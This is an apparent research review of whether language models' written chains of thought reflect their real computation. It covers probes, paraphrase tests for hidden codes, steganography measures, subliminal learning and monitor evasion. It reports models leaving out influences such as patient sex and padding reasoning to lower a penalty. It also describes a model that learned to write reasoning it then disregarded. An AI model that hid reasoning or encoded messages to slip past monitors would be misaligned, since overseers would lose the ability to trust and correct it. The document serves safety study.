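The 99.5% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a question counts if any one of many attempts succeeds. A chain of 150 tokens and 16 layers allows 2,400 possible transplants. If each had an independent 1 in 500 chance of success, about 99% of questions would still have at least one success. The average success rate is more informative, and it was 34% for vectors from the first quarter of the chain and 22% for those from the last quarter. The content of the vectors also mattered. When the team replaced the vectors in successful transplants with random ones of the same size, only 20.7% of the transplants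 still worked.

However, the transplanted vectors may have prompted the model to reason rather than supplied part of a solution. The model could write up to 400 tokens after the transplant. It was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just an answer, which is hardly more often than without a transplant. Vectors from verbs worked much better than vectors from the numbers in a calculation (42% against 13%). When the model had enough room to write, the same layer and relative position, early in the chain, worked for 71 to 80% of the questions.

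These results are consistent with many of the transplants simply switching the model back to working step by step. Transplanting vectors from a different question would help test this, as it would for the animal names. Either way, the model usually needed to write the steps again to get the right answer.

### Is the value there before the model writes it?

Kudo and colleagues concluded that models compute intermediate values while writing the chain, rather than finishing the work first and then reporting it. They used probes on problems in which the answer depends on a sub-answer. The probes identified the sub-answer about half the time before the chain began, and 95 to 100% of the time within it.

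*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) shows that a probe can fail to find a value that is present. The paper uses minimal pairs, prompts that differ in a single token, so any difference between later states must come from that token. This method recovered a digit in the question from the model's state at the end of the prompt, with an average accuracy of at least 79% in all four models tested. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, never exceeded 52%, even after training on 45,000 questions.

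A successful probe does not prove computation either. In one model, even an irrelevant colour word in the question left a readable trace at the end of the prompt, so a probe that seems to find the sum of two numbers might only be reading the two numbers.

Shalev Merin replaced internal states instead. Consider these two problems, which have the same answer:

- *a* = 1 + *b*, *b* = 3 + 2, so *a* = 6
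- *a* = 2 + *b*, *b* = 3 + 1, so *a* = 6

Suppose we run the first problem but replace the states at all five positions between the equation for *b* and the position that produces the answer with those from the second problem. If these states carry the value of *b*, the model should compute 1 + 4 and answer 5, which is wrong for both problems. When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer without a chain, it gave this answer in only 0.2 to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the states at the changed digit in the equation itself produced the predicted answer in 88 to 90% of pairs.

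The model therefore seems to have read the digits again just before answering; it didn't work out *b* at its equation and pass only that value along. In pairs of problems with different answers, replacing the five positions did produce the other problem's answer 8% of the time, mostly because of the equals sign right before the answer. A weak trace of the answer, or of the numbers needed for it, may therefore form slightly early.

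These results fit Kudo and colleagues' conclusion, but they come from direct answers to very simple sums in one model. When the model writes a chain, the method can't determine whether it has computed *b* before writing it. With chains in the short format "b = 5, a = 6", replacing the state at the end of *b*'s equation changed the *b* that the model wrote in 96% of pairs. But replacing only the part of that state that records the equation's last digit had the same effect, so the state may contain only one of the numbers to be added, rather than the value of *b*.

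The evidence is much clearer once the model has written *b*. Four tokens later it needs *b* to compute *a*, and changing the part of its state that represents *b* at the written digit changed *a* in 81% of pairs. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' result, in a model that had seen only a few worked examples of the format.

### Cutting the chain short

All of these tasks largely require the model to use its working. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran two tests on ordinary questions, using the same Anthropic model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions as in their filler-dot test. In the first, they cut off the chain after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. In the second, they had a language model rewrite a sentence to include a mistake, then let the original model continue from there. One question was to find 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. After a rewritten step with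 20% in place of 24%, the model arrived at 6% and chose 4.67% from the options.

The table shows four of the eight sets. The middle columns give roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the researchers intervened.

| Questions | Chain cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy gained from the chain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | +15.3 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | +1.0 |
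| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 12% | 23% | −4.7 |
| Easy science (ARC Easy) | 2% | 7% | +0.8 |

On easy science questions, the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote any reasoning. On algebra questions, the full chain led to a different answer than no chain in more than 60% of cases. But a model can depend on its chain without becoming much more accurate. On the logic questions, the chain often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point.

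Both tests can understate how much a model relies on its chain. If a model corrects an inserted mistake, it will give the same answer as if it had not used the chain. A model that gives the right answer after half a chain may have needed that half and done the rest internally. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their chains in most of the tasks, so results from 2023 may not hold for current models.

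### Answers that come before the reasoning ends

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) updated this work in *Reasoning Theater* with two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. At many points along each chain, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They trained probes on the internal states of the tokens so far, interrupted the model and made it answer, and asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge from the text so far whether the first model had settled on an answer. The probes used attention to combine states from many tokens, because probes on single tokens did little better than guessing.

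On MMLU-Redux, a broad test of mostly factual knowledge, the probes and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the text revealed the answer only later. For 215 of 522 questions, the probe on DeepSeek-R1 was at least 90% confident in the final answer throughout. On one of the questions, about what people meant by "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident before the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

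On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods instead started close to chance and improved gradually. To measure how far the text lagged behind the probe, Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe's and the text reader's accuracy rose along the chain. A difference near zero means they rose at about the same rate.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
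| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the hard questions, the text thus revealed the answer about as early as DeepSeek-R1's internal states did, but for GPT-OSS much of the gap remained. In smaller relatives of DeepSeek-R1, the answers to the same MMLU questions generally became readable later in the chain, presumably because these models store less knowledge and have to work more out.

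Some of the reasoning on MMLU was also genuine. In a question about Python, the probe initially predicted an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed at around the same time. Across DeepSeek-R1's MMLU chains, such expressions of doubt or sudden insight were about half as common per step when the probe was confident throughout as when it was not. The team found no consistent pattern in whether the text or the model's internal state changed first.

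Here too, a probe may read information that the model does not use. In one of Shalev Merin's tests, a probe could identify a country almost perfectly at the last token of a prompt, but replacing the whole state there had no effect on the answer. The forced answers are better evidence, because the model itself produces them. Boppana and colleagues also tried ending DeepSeek-R1's chain as soon as the probe was 95% confident and taking the probe's answer. On MMLU, this kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, with a threshold of 80%, it also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. So even on hard questions, much of the text can come after the model has effectively decided.

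The text can lag behind the model's internal states without being false. Gemini had instructions to give no answer if the partial chain was not enough to identify one, so the text would appear to lag if the model was still checking each option. But someone who relied on the text to tell when the model had settled on an answer would often find out late.

### Why some problems force a model to write

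Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might reason in its chain of thought. It may tend to do so even on problems it could solve without writing. Or it may have to, because a computation with too many serial steps for one forward pass requires the chain as working memory.

This explains most of the results so far. A model can recall a fact in one pass, so its answer may not depend on the chain. Long multiplication takes a small model more than one pass, so it has to write down its carries and use them. Pan and colleagues describe an analysis of 20 benchmarks with a similar pattern, in which chains of thought helped much more with maths and symbolic logic than with other subjects.

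Emmons, Jenner and colleagues apply the distinction to safety in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They accept that a chain can be a rationalisation, written to justify an answer the model already has. But they treat detecting severe harm as a separate problem, because a model may need its chain to carry out the harm. On this view, a model that has to reason its way to a harmful act will find it hard to hide that reasoning from someone who reads the chain.

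Dhoot repeated part of this work in 2026 with 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints about the answer without acknowledging it. When a hint took some computation to decode, they followed it at close to the baseline rate. This only partly supports the argument, because a model that doesn't try to decode a difficult hint has no reasoning about it to hide.

The argument concerns the number of consecutive steps a question requires, which isn't the same as its difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 could not answer most GPQA questions immediately, but that doesn't prove that 61 layers are too few for them. The model may not recall the right fact until it has written about the subject, or it may have too little room for computation at one position, in which case filler tokens might also help. A model may therefore need a chain of thought for a question that another transformer of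 the same depth could answer without one.

Korbak and colleagues also expect fewer tasks to require a written chain of thought as models improve and do more complex reasoning internally. GPT-6 Astra's immediate answers are consistent with this. Latent reasoning could remove the need for a written chain altogether. It is also unclear whether the most serious harms require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many do, especially those that involve planning and avoiding detection, but that some dangerous actions may require very little.

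### Necessary but incomplete

If a problem forces the model to write a chain of thought, the chain must contain something the model needs, but it may leave out some of what affected the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which the chain was essential but left out an important influence.

One of their tasks was to choose among ten possible thyroid diagnoses using 22 details about a patient, such as age, sex and laboratory values. They counted a chain as necessary if the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1% when made to answer immediately. This rules out rationalisation, because the model did not have the answer before it wrote the chain.

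To find out whether a detail mattered, they removed it from the question and sampled up to 2,000 chains with it and as many without. If the model is right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it, the detail must have helped in at least 10 of every 50 correct responses, or 20%. In general, the minimum share is

*R* = (*p*<sub>with</sub> − *p*<sub>without</sub>) / *p*<sub>with</sub>

For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct responses on average, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never used either in its written reasoning. The researchers had another language model check this, and its labels matched their own about 95% of the time. Many chains began by listing the patient's details, including sex, but the checker didn't count listing alone as use. On a second medical task, the chains also understated the influence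 of sex and age.

Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model used the chain for most of the diagnosis but took the patient's sex into account only at the end, in a single pass. They had the model write a chain without knowing the sex. At the point where its answer settled, they added the sex to the question, left the chain and its internal states unchanged, and asked for a diagnosis. The effect was only about 7% as large as when the model knew the sex from the beginning, or 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have gone through the chain. Knowing the sex changed what the model wrote, although the model did not give it as a reason.

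This could happen without any code or intent to conceal. If a detail makes the model slightly more likely to mention one condition first, that choice of words passes on the detail's influence, and every sentence may still look like sound medical reasoning. As Bürger and colleagues acknowledge, no chain could list every such influence. But a person checking for bias would want to know about a detail that decides a fifth of the correct diagnoses. The experiments covered four models, each with at most 31 billion parameters, on harmless tasks.

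Bürger and colleagues suggest that whether a reader can find something in the chain depends on whether the model needs the chain to process that particular thing. They expect it to appear in the text when the model has to devote many consecutive passes to it. They think this was probably the case in the experiments by Emmons and colleagues, which found almost no failures. A plan with ten dependent steps would then be harder to leave out than a prejudice, which can influence many small choices without taking up a step of its own.

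Even then, the model only has to write something it can read back itself. The depth measure from Brown-Cohen and colleagues is based on the assumption that written tokens are interpretable, so it can't show that people can read them too.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose checking that assumption by testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the chain alone, and by examining what training rewarded. They think that learning to predict human text still shapes the chain more than rewards for correct answers do, but that this could change if developers greatly expand training by reward.

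## Can the tokens work as a code with a meaning other than the one they show?

In principle, a transformer can compute just as well with arbitrary words like "teapot" and "Tuesday" standing for arrangements of cups as with the arrangements themselves. This doesn't show whether models trained in the usual way ever use such a code. Reading their chains of thought can't show it either, because a good code would look like ordinary reasoning. The most direct test is to reword a chain and see whether accuracy falls.

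### Rewording the chain

Suppose a model uses a numbered list when some condition holds and a bulleted list when it doesn't, then later uses the list style to recover that bit. A reader would notice nothing. But if someone rewrote the chain with the same content and picked the list style at random, the bit would be lost, and the model should get more answers wrong.

Lanham and colleagues tried this in 2023 on the Anthropic model and the eight sets of multiple-choice questions from their other tests. A second model reworded the beginning of each chain, and the original model wrote the rest and answered. Accuracy stayed about the same on nearly all the sets, however much of the chain the second model reworded. It fell only on the easy science questions, where a code would be surprising because the answers hardly depended on the chain. On most of the other sets, the chain had added little accuracy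 to begin with, so rewording it couldn't lower accuracy much.

Fabien Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, tested an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains. He took 10,000 of its chains that had led to correct answers on maths problems and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. He then fine-tuned one copy of the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) on the original chains and another on the paraphrases. In the final test, each copy wrote its own chain from start to finish. If the original chains had contained a useful code that the paraphrases lacked, the copy trained on the originals should have done better, but the two were almost equally accurate.

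This is less direct than rewording each paragraph as the model writes it, but Roger found that such interruptions distract the model. Asking it to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, even with no rewording, lowered its accuracy by 7%. A drop in accuracy after live rewording would therefore be hard to interpret.

The paraphrases also have to break the link between the text's form and its content. If a paraphraser merely swapped numbered and bulleted lists, a code based on list style would survive, because the two cases would still look different. Roger therefore told the paraphraser to standardise the format, and sampled its output with some randomness. In the discussion of his post, he estimates that this broke at least a fifth of any such link. The whole code could then contribute at most about five times the gap between the two copies, or roughly 7 percentage points, compared with more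 than 50 for the chain as a whole. He says a gap of about 5 points in a new model would worry him a lot, since the same reasoning would allow a code that contributes 25.

The estimate assumes that breaking a fifth of a code removes about a fifth of its benefit. But a redundant code, in which the model records the same bit in several ways, could lose a fifth of its signals and still work. Roger himself calls the argument a rough sketch and points out that a small part of the visible reasoning might account for most of the chain's benefit.

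He also checked whether the chains helped just by adding positions. A weaker base model that learned to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering did poorly, as did one that learned to answer with an empty chain. The chains' content therefore mattered, even if the exact wording was unimportant.

### Repeating the test on later models

Anthropic has since repeated the procedure on stronger models. For Claude Opus 4.6, it used 11,000 maths chains and a new paraphraser that copied fewer long passages word for word (*System Card*, 2026). The two fine-tuned copies scored very similarly on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, with 16 attempts at each. With so few problems, a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance, so the result rules out a large contribution from a code but not a small one. In April 2026, Anthropic reported the same outcome for Claude Mythos Preview,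 using 9,000 chains and an internal maths benchmark.

Both tests used chains from before training ended. Most of the reinforcement learning was already over by then, and Anthropic expects that a code would emerge gradually, if at all. But later models may differ. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as one of the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its chain of thought.

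All these tests used maths problems, and training may have given the models little reason to develop a code for maths. One reader of Roger's post suggested that a code is more likely when training penalises long chains. Roger replied that his results mostly rule out the version of this idea in which English is so inefficient that even mild pressure on length produces a lot of hidden reasoning. He agreed that chains written under tighter length limits would be worth testing.

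*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) explains how the test can mislead in both directions. The two copies may do equally well even though the original chains contain a code, either because the code survives paraphrasing or because the base model can't learn it from a few thousand examples. The copy trained on paraphrases may do worse even though there is no code, because the paraphraser dropped a real step or wrote in a style that is harder to learn. If the base model fails to learn the code, the copy trained on the original chains should do worse than the model that wrote them, so it would also help to compare those two.

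Some codes would survive even a perfect paraphrase. The program that writes every number ten too high would write "the total so far is 52" when the total is 42. A paraphraser could change this to "that gives us 52 so far", but a faithful paraphrase has to keep the number. A paraphrase that keeps the order of the argument may also preserve the influence of a patient's sex on the medical chains that Bürger and colleagues studied, if that influence works partly through which condition the model mentions first. Roger calls codes like the shifted numbers "semantic encoded reasoning". He guesses that current models use them as little as they use codes in wording and format, but his test doesn't cover them.

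### Two readers of the same chain

Anwar and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on rewording. If a chain contains a code, it should help the model that wrote it more than it helps an equally capable model that doesn't know the code. They give both models the question with and without the chain, make them answer immediately, and record how many points of accuracy each gains from the chain. If the writer gains *I*<sub>w</sub> and the outsider *I*<sub>o</sub>, the normalised gap is

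*G* = 1 − *I*<sub>o</sub> / *I*<sub>w</sub>

If the chain raises the writer's accuracy by 50 points and the outsider's by 15, the gap is 0.7, so the outsider can't use 70% of the chain's benefit to the writer. If both gain equally, the gap is zero.

The team tested the measure on codes it had created. In one task, models had to track a coin through a series of flips. One model had learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another had learned two code words for each side. With an outsider that had learned none of the words, the gap was 0.70 for the first model and 0.92 for the second. When the first model was the outsider reading the second model's chains, the gap was only 0.29, although it lacked two code words, as many as the outsider in the 0.70 case. The measure therefore depends on how well a particular outsider can interpret the code, not only on how much of the code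 it lacks. When outsiders had more tokens to reason about a chain, they more often inferred the meanings of "Sun" and "Moon", and the gap shrank.

Another test used ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so that "heads" becomes "urnqf". The writer read the plain chain, while the outsider read a version with some or all of its words enciphered. When the researchers wrote the numbers as words, the gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1 as they enciphered more of the text. When they kept the numbers as digits, which ROT13 doesn't change, the gap for predicting the answer stayed near zero. For these questions, the outsider could get nearly everything it needed from the numbers, much as the small model trained by Zhu and colleagues could multiply using chains that contained no words.

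By design, the measure excludes information that any capable reader could pick up. In another experiment, a model had to summarise loan applications and then decide on each one from its own summary. In the biased data, every English applicant was rejected and every Welsh one accepted, but training penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe English applicants in a negative tone and Welsh applicants in a positive one. An ordinary model that read the summaries predicted the decisions as accurately as the trained one (88% for both), so there was no gap. The summaries never stated the reason for a decision, but they weren't written in a private code.

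A suitable outsider is hard to find. When Anwar and colleagues used a smaller model, the gap was sometimes negative, because the weaker model did worse without the chain and gained more from it. A positive gap could also arise without a hidden code, for example because the chain is in the writer's own style.

### Numbers that only one kind of reader can use

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case of text that affects only certain readers. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

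The numbers don't encode "owl" in a way that a reader could learn. The effect largely disappeared when the copy came from a different base model, and a model that only had the lists in its prompt did not pick up the preference. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about gradient-based training. Suppose two networks start from the same weights and one changes slightly, for example by acquiring a preference for owls. If the other then takes a small training step to imitate the first one's output, on any subject, its weights move towards the first network's or at least not away from them. Over thousands of examples, many small differences in how often the first network produces each number add up to shift the second towards the preference for owls.

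This differs from a code in a chain of thought because the numbers act on the weights during training, while a model that reasons in code has to write down a result and read it back within a single answer, with its weights fixed. The experiment does show that a text can carry a specific influence without looking suspicious to a filter or a person. It also complicates Roger's test, in which the base model learned from chains written by its own descendant. The original chains could have passed on some of the descendant's ability, as the owl lists passed on a preference, and paraphrasing might have removed this effect. A gap between the two copies would then not have proved that the chains contained a code, but there was hardly any gap.

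### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2026) asked whether the tokens' apparent meaning matters, rather than whether they have a second one. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. The chains in the training data were logs of A* search, a standard algorithm that repeatedly extends the most promising path so far, judged by its length and the estimated distance remaining. Because A* has exact rules, a program can check every line of a log, which nobody can do for an English chain of thought.

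Models that learned to write a log before the path did much better than models trained on paths alone. But even models trained only on flawless logs sometimes wrote an invalid log and then a valid path.

The researchers then paired each maze with an unrelated log. Models trained on this data solved about as many mazes as those trained on matching logs, and did better on kinds of problems that weren't in the training data. In another experiment, reinforcement learning made the models' answers more accurate but didn't make their logs more valid. The length of the logs also had little to do with how much computation a problem required.

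A private code is an unlikely explanation for the benefit that models got from mismatched logs. The logs in their training data were unrelated to the mazes, so a model that imitated the data well would write a log that contained almost no information about the maze in front of it, in any code. The model may instead have worked on the maze internally at the positions of the log, as models do with filler. Or the logs may have helped only during training, since a log from any maze shows which squares are next to each other and how a path can continue. Deleting the logs at test time would help to distinguish these explanations, as it did for pause tokens.

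The result applies only partly to large language models. These small networks had never seen language, so only the logs tied their tokens to a meaning. A pretrained model already strongly associates words and numbers with particular meanings, and when Zhu and colleagues altered a written carry, their fine-tuned Qwen model usually calculated with the false value. A mismatched log contained nothing for the model to rely on. It is still risky to judge a large language model's chain by its answer, because a model can reach the right answer after a wrong chain.

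### Reasoning in invented tokens

The clearest way to remove ordinary meaning from a chain is to give the model new tokens that never had any. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 such tokens to the vocabularies of three open models and trained the models to write up to 128 of them before responding. A chain might read "C AE F A BB D", where each group of letters is the name of one token.

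At first the new tokens have random embeddings and are useless. The training gives them a function in repeated rounds, each with two phases:

1. The model sees a question, an ordinary written chain, a sequence of invented tokens and the answer. The invented tokens can attend to the question and the written chain, but the answer can attend only to the question and the invented tokens. Anything useful in the written chain therefore has to reach the answer through the vectors at the invented tokens.
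2. The researchers take the written chain away. The model produces a sequence of invented tokens from the question alone and trains on that sequence together with the right answer.

In the first round, the invented tokens in phase 1 are random. From the second round on, the model chooses them. After three rounds, reinforcement learning rewards sequences that lead to responses another language model judges to be good.

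The table compares the results for Qwen3-8B with those for the same model after similar training on chains in words. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for HotpotQA, where the score measures how closely answers to questions about linked facts match the reference answers. The token counts include the response.

| Benchmark | Score with words | Tokens with words | Score with invented tokens | Tokens with invented tokens |
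|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.6 | 1,671 | 90.8 | 144 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.5 | 1,382 | 50.5 | 174 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.6 | 9,343 | 24.4 | 3,438 |
| HotpotQA | 58.1 | 735 | 58.8 | 171 |

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the model used 11.6 times fewer tokens and lost less than two points. The saving on AIME, the hardest of the four, is less impressive than it looks. The model could write no more than 128 invented tokens, so at least 3,300 of the 3,438 tokens must have been ordinary text in the response. The model probably still did much of the working on those problems in words, but in the response instead of the chain of thought.

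The model also did fairly well on MATH-500 without either kind of chain, getting 78.6% right with a row of identical pause tokens and hardly any other text. The model using the invented tokens scored 12 points higher at about the same length, but it had also had much more training, including the phases with written chains, so the difference can't be attributed to the choice of token alone.

Ramji and colleagues tested whether the order of the invented tokens mattered by shuffling them before the model answered. After reinforcement learning, shuffling lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%. Before reinforcement learning, it had lowered accuracy by only 4.2 points, so the model had come to depend more on the order. Cutting the sequence off after 32 tokens lowered accuracy to 84.6%. With chains written in words, shuffling the steps lowered accuracy by 11 points, and cutting the chains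 to 32 tokens reduced it by 11.8.

They regard the effect of shuffling as compelling evidence that the model had learned to combine the tokens into meaningful sequences. The effect could also come from unfamiliarity, because the model had never trained on shuffled sequences and an unfamiliar pattern can do harm by itself, as scrambled counting did in DeepSeek V3. A better test would be to swap in the sequence the model wrote for another question. If the tokens encode interim results, the swap should sometimes push the model towards the other question's answer.

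Ramji and colleagues report that the main trends held for vocabularies of 1 to 512 invented tokens. With a vocabulary of one, every token is identical and only the length of the sequence can vary. If the trends do hold at that size, part of the benefit must come from the extra positions or from the training, regardless of which tokens the model chooses.

During reinforcement learning, the model came to use one token, F, far more than any other, and the frequencies of the rest fell off roughly as word frequencies do in human languages. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reuses tokens for meaningful concepts. The uneven frequencies also mean that the tokens carry less than the 6 bits each that they could if all 64 were equally likely. Nobody has yet provided a dictionary of what the tokens mean, and they may not form a language.

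The experiment shows that a model can do without words in its chain of thought on some benchmarks, and that the order of the tokens it writes instead affects the answer. It doesn't show how much of the computation passes through the choice of tokens and how much happens in the vectors at their positions. These tokens also aren't a disguise, because anyone can see that the chain is unreadable.

### Reading a cipher from the inside

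People may be able to read a model's internal states even when the model writes in a code they can't read. Fang and Marks (2025) tested this in *Unsupervised Decoding of Encoded Reasoning Using Language Model Interpretability*. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its chain of thought in ROT13 and its final answers in normal English. Then they tried to recover the reasoning from the model's internal vectors alone.

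The logit lens translated the chain into English well, and most accurately in the middle-to-late layers. A word such as "heads" tended to become readable before the final layers produced the pieces of its encoded form, "urnqf". Fang and Marks then had a language model turn the raw lens readings into fluent sentences. The combined method reconstructed much of the reasoning without any examples of the cipher paired with its translation.

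This suggests that the model still reasoned largely in its usual representations and applied the cipher on top. It would have to encode each word as it wrote and decode it as it read, and Levy and colleagues expect this kind of extra work to keep models close to ordinary language. Anyone with access to the model's internal states can also use the lens to read the reasoning without decoding the cipher.

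But ROT13 is close to the easiest case. It is common on the internet, so the model had almost certainly seen it before, and each enciphered word has exactly one English equivalent that the lens can recover. A code that developed during training might not have such equivalents. The invented tokens would be a harder test, since F need not correspond to any English word.

### Two questions in one answer

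A model might hide its work on one problem in the wording of sensible reasoning about another. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B two maths questions and penalised visible work on the second in its reasoning about the first. They found no sign that the model hid work this way. But it had little reason to, since it could still work out the second answer openly in a separate block of reasoning.

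The team also tried a reward that made this second block costly. They subtracted its share of the total reasoning:

penalty = *r*<sub>2</sub> / (*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub>)

where *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are the lengths of the two blocks. A model could lower the penalty by moving work on the second question into the first block, and with a monitor checking that block, it would have to do so in some form the monitor didn't recognise.

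The model lowered the penalty in an easier way, by padding its reasoning about the first question while still solving the second one openly. If both blocks have 100 tokens, the penalty is 0.5, but if the first grows to 900 tokens and the second stays the same length, the penalty falls to 0.1. Accuracy on the second question fell when the researchers deleted the second block, but not when they deleted the first.

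None of the rewards in the two-question experiments led the model to encode work on one question in its reasoning about the other. This is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't easily produce such a code, at least while there are simpler ways to earn the reward. It is weak evidence about whether the model could learn one, because those simpler ways were available throughout training. The experiments also used only one model and fairly easy questions.

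With single questions, the same team did see a word take on a function other than its usual one. They rewarded the model for answering correctly when a base model reading the same chain would answer wrongly. The model learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait" or "however", continue with reasoning that led to a wrong conclusion, and then give the first answer anyway. "Wait" normally signals a correction, but here it marked the point after which the model disregarded the reasoning. A paraphrase would have preserved this trick, since it depended on the order of the argument and not on exact wording. The right answer was still readable in the chain, and anyone who compared the chain's conclusion with the final answer would have seen that they disagreed.

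Using a word as a signal in this way is much easier than carrying out a disguised calculation. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) found that models have more trouble learning to reason within innocent-looking text than learning to hide a known message in it or to reason in an openly unreadable code.
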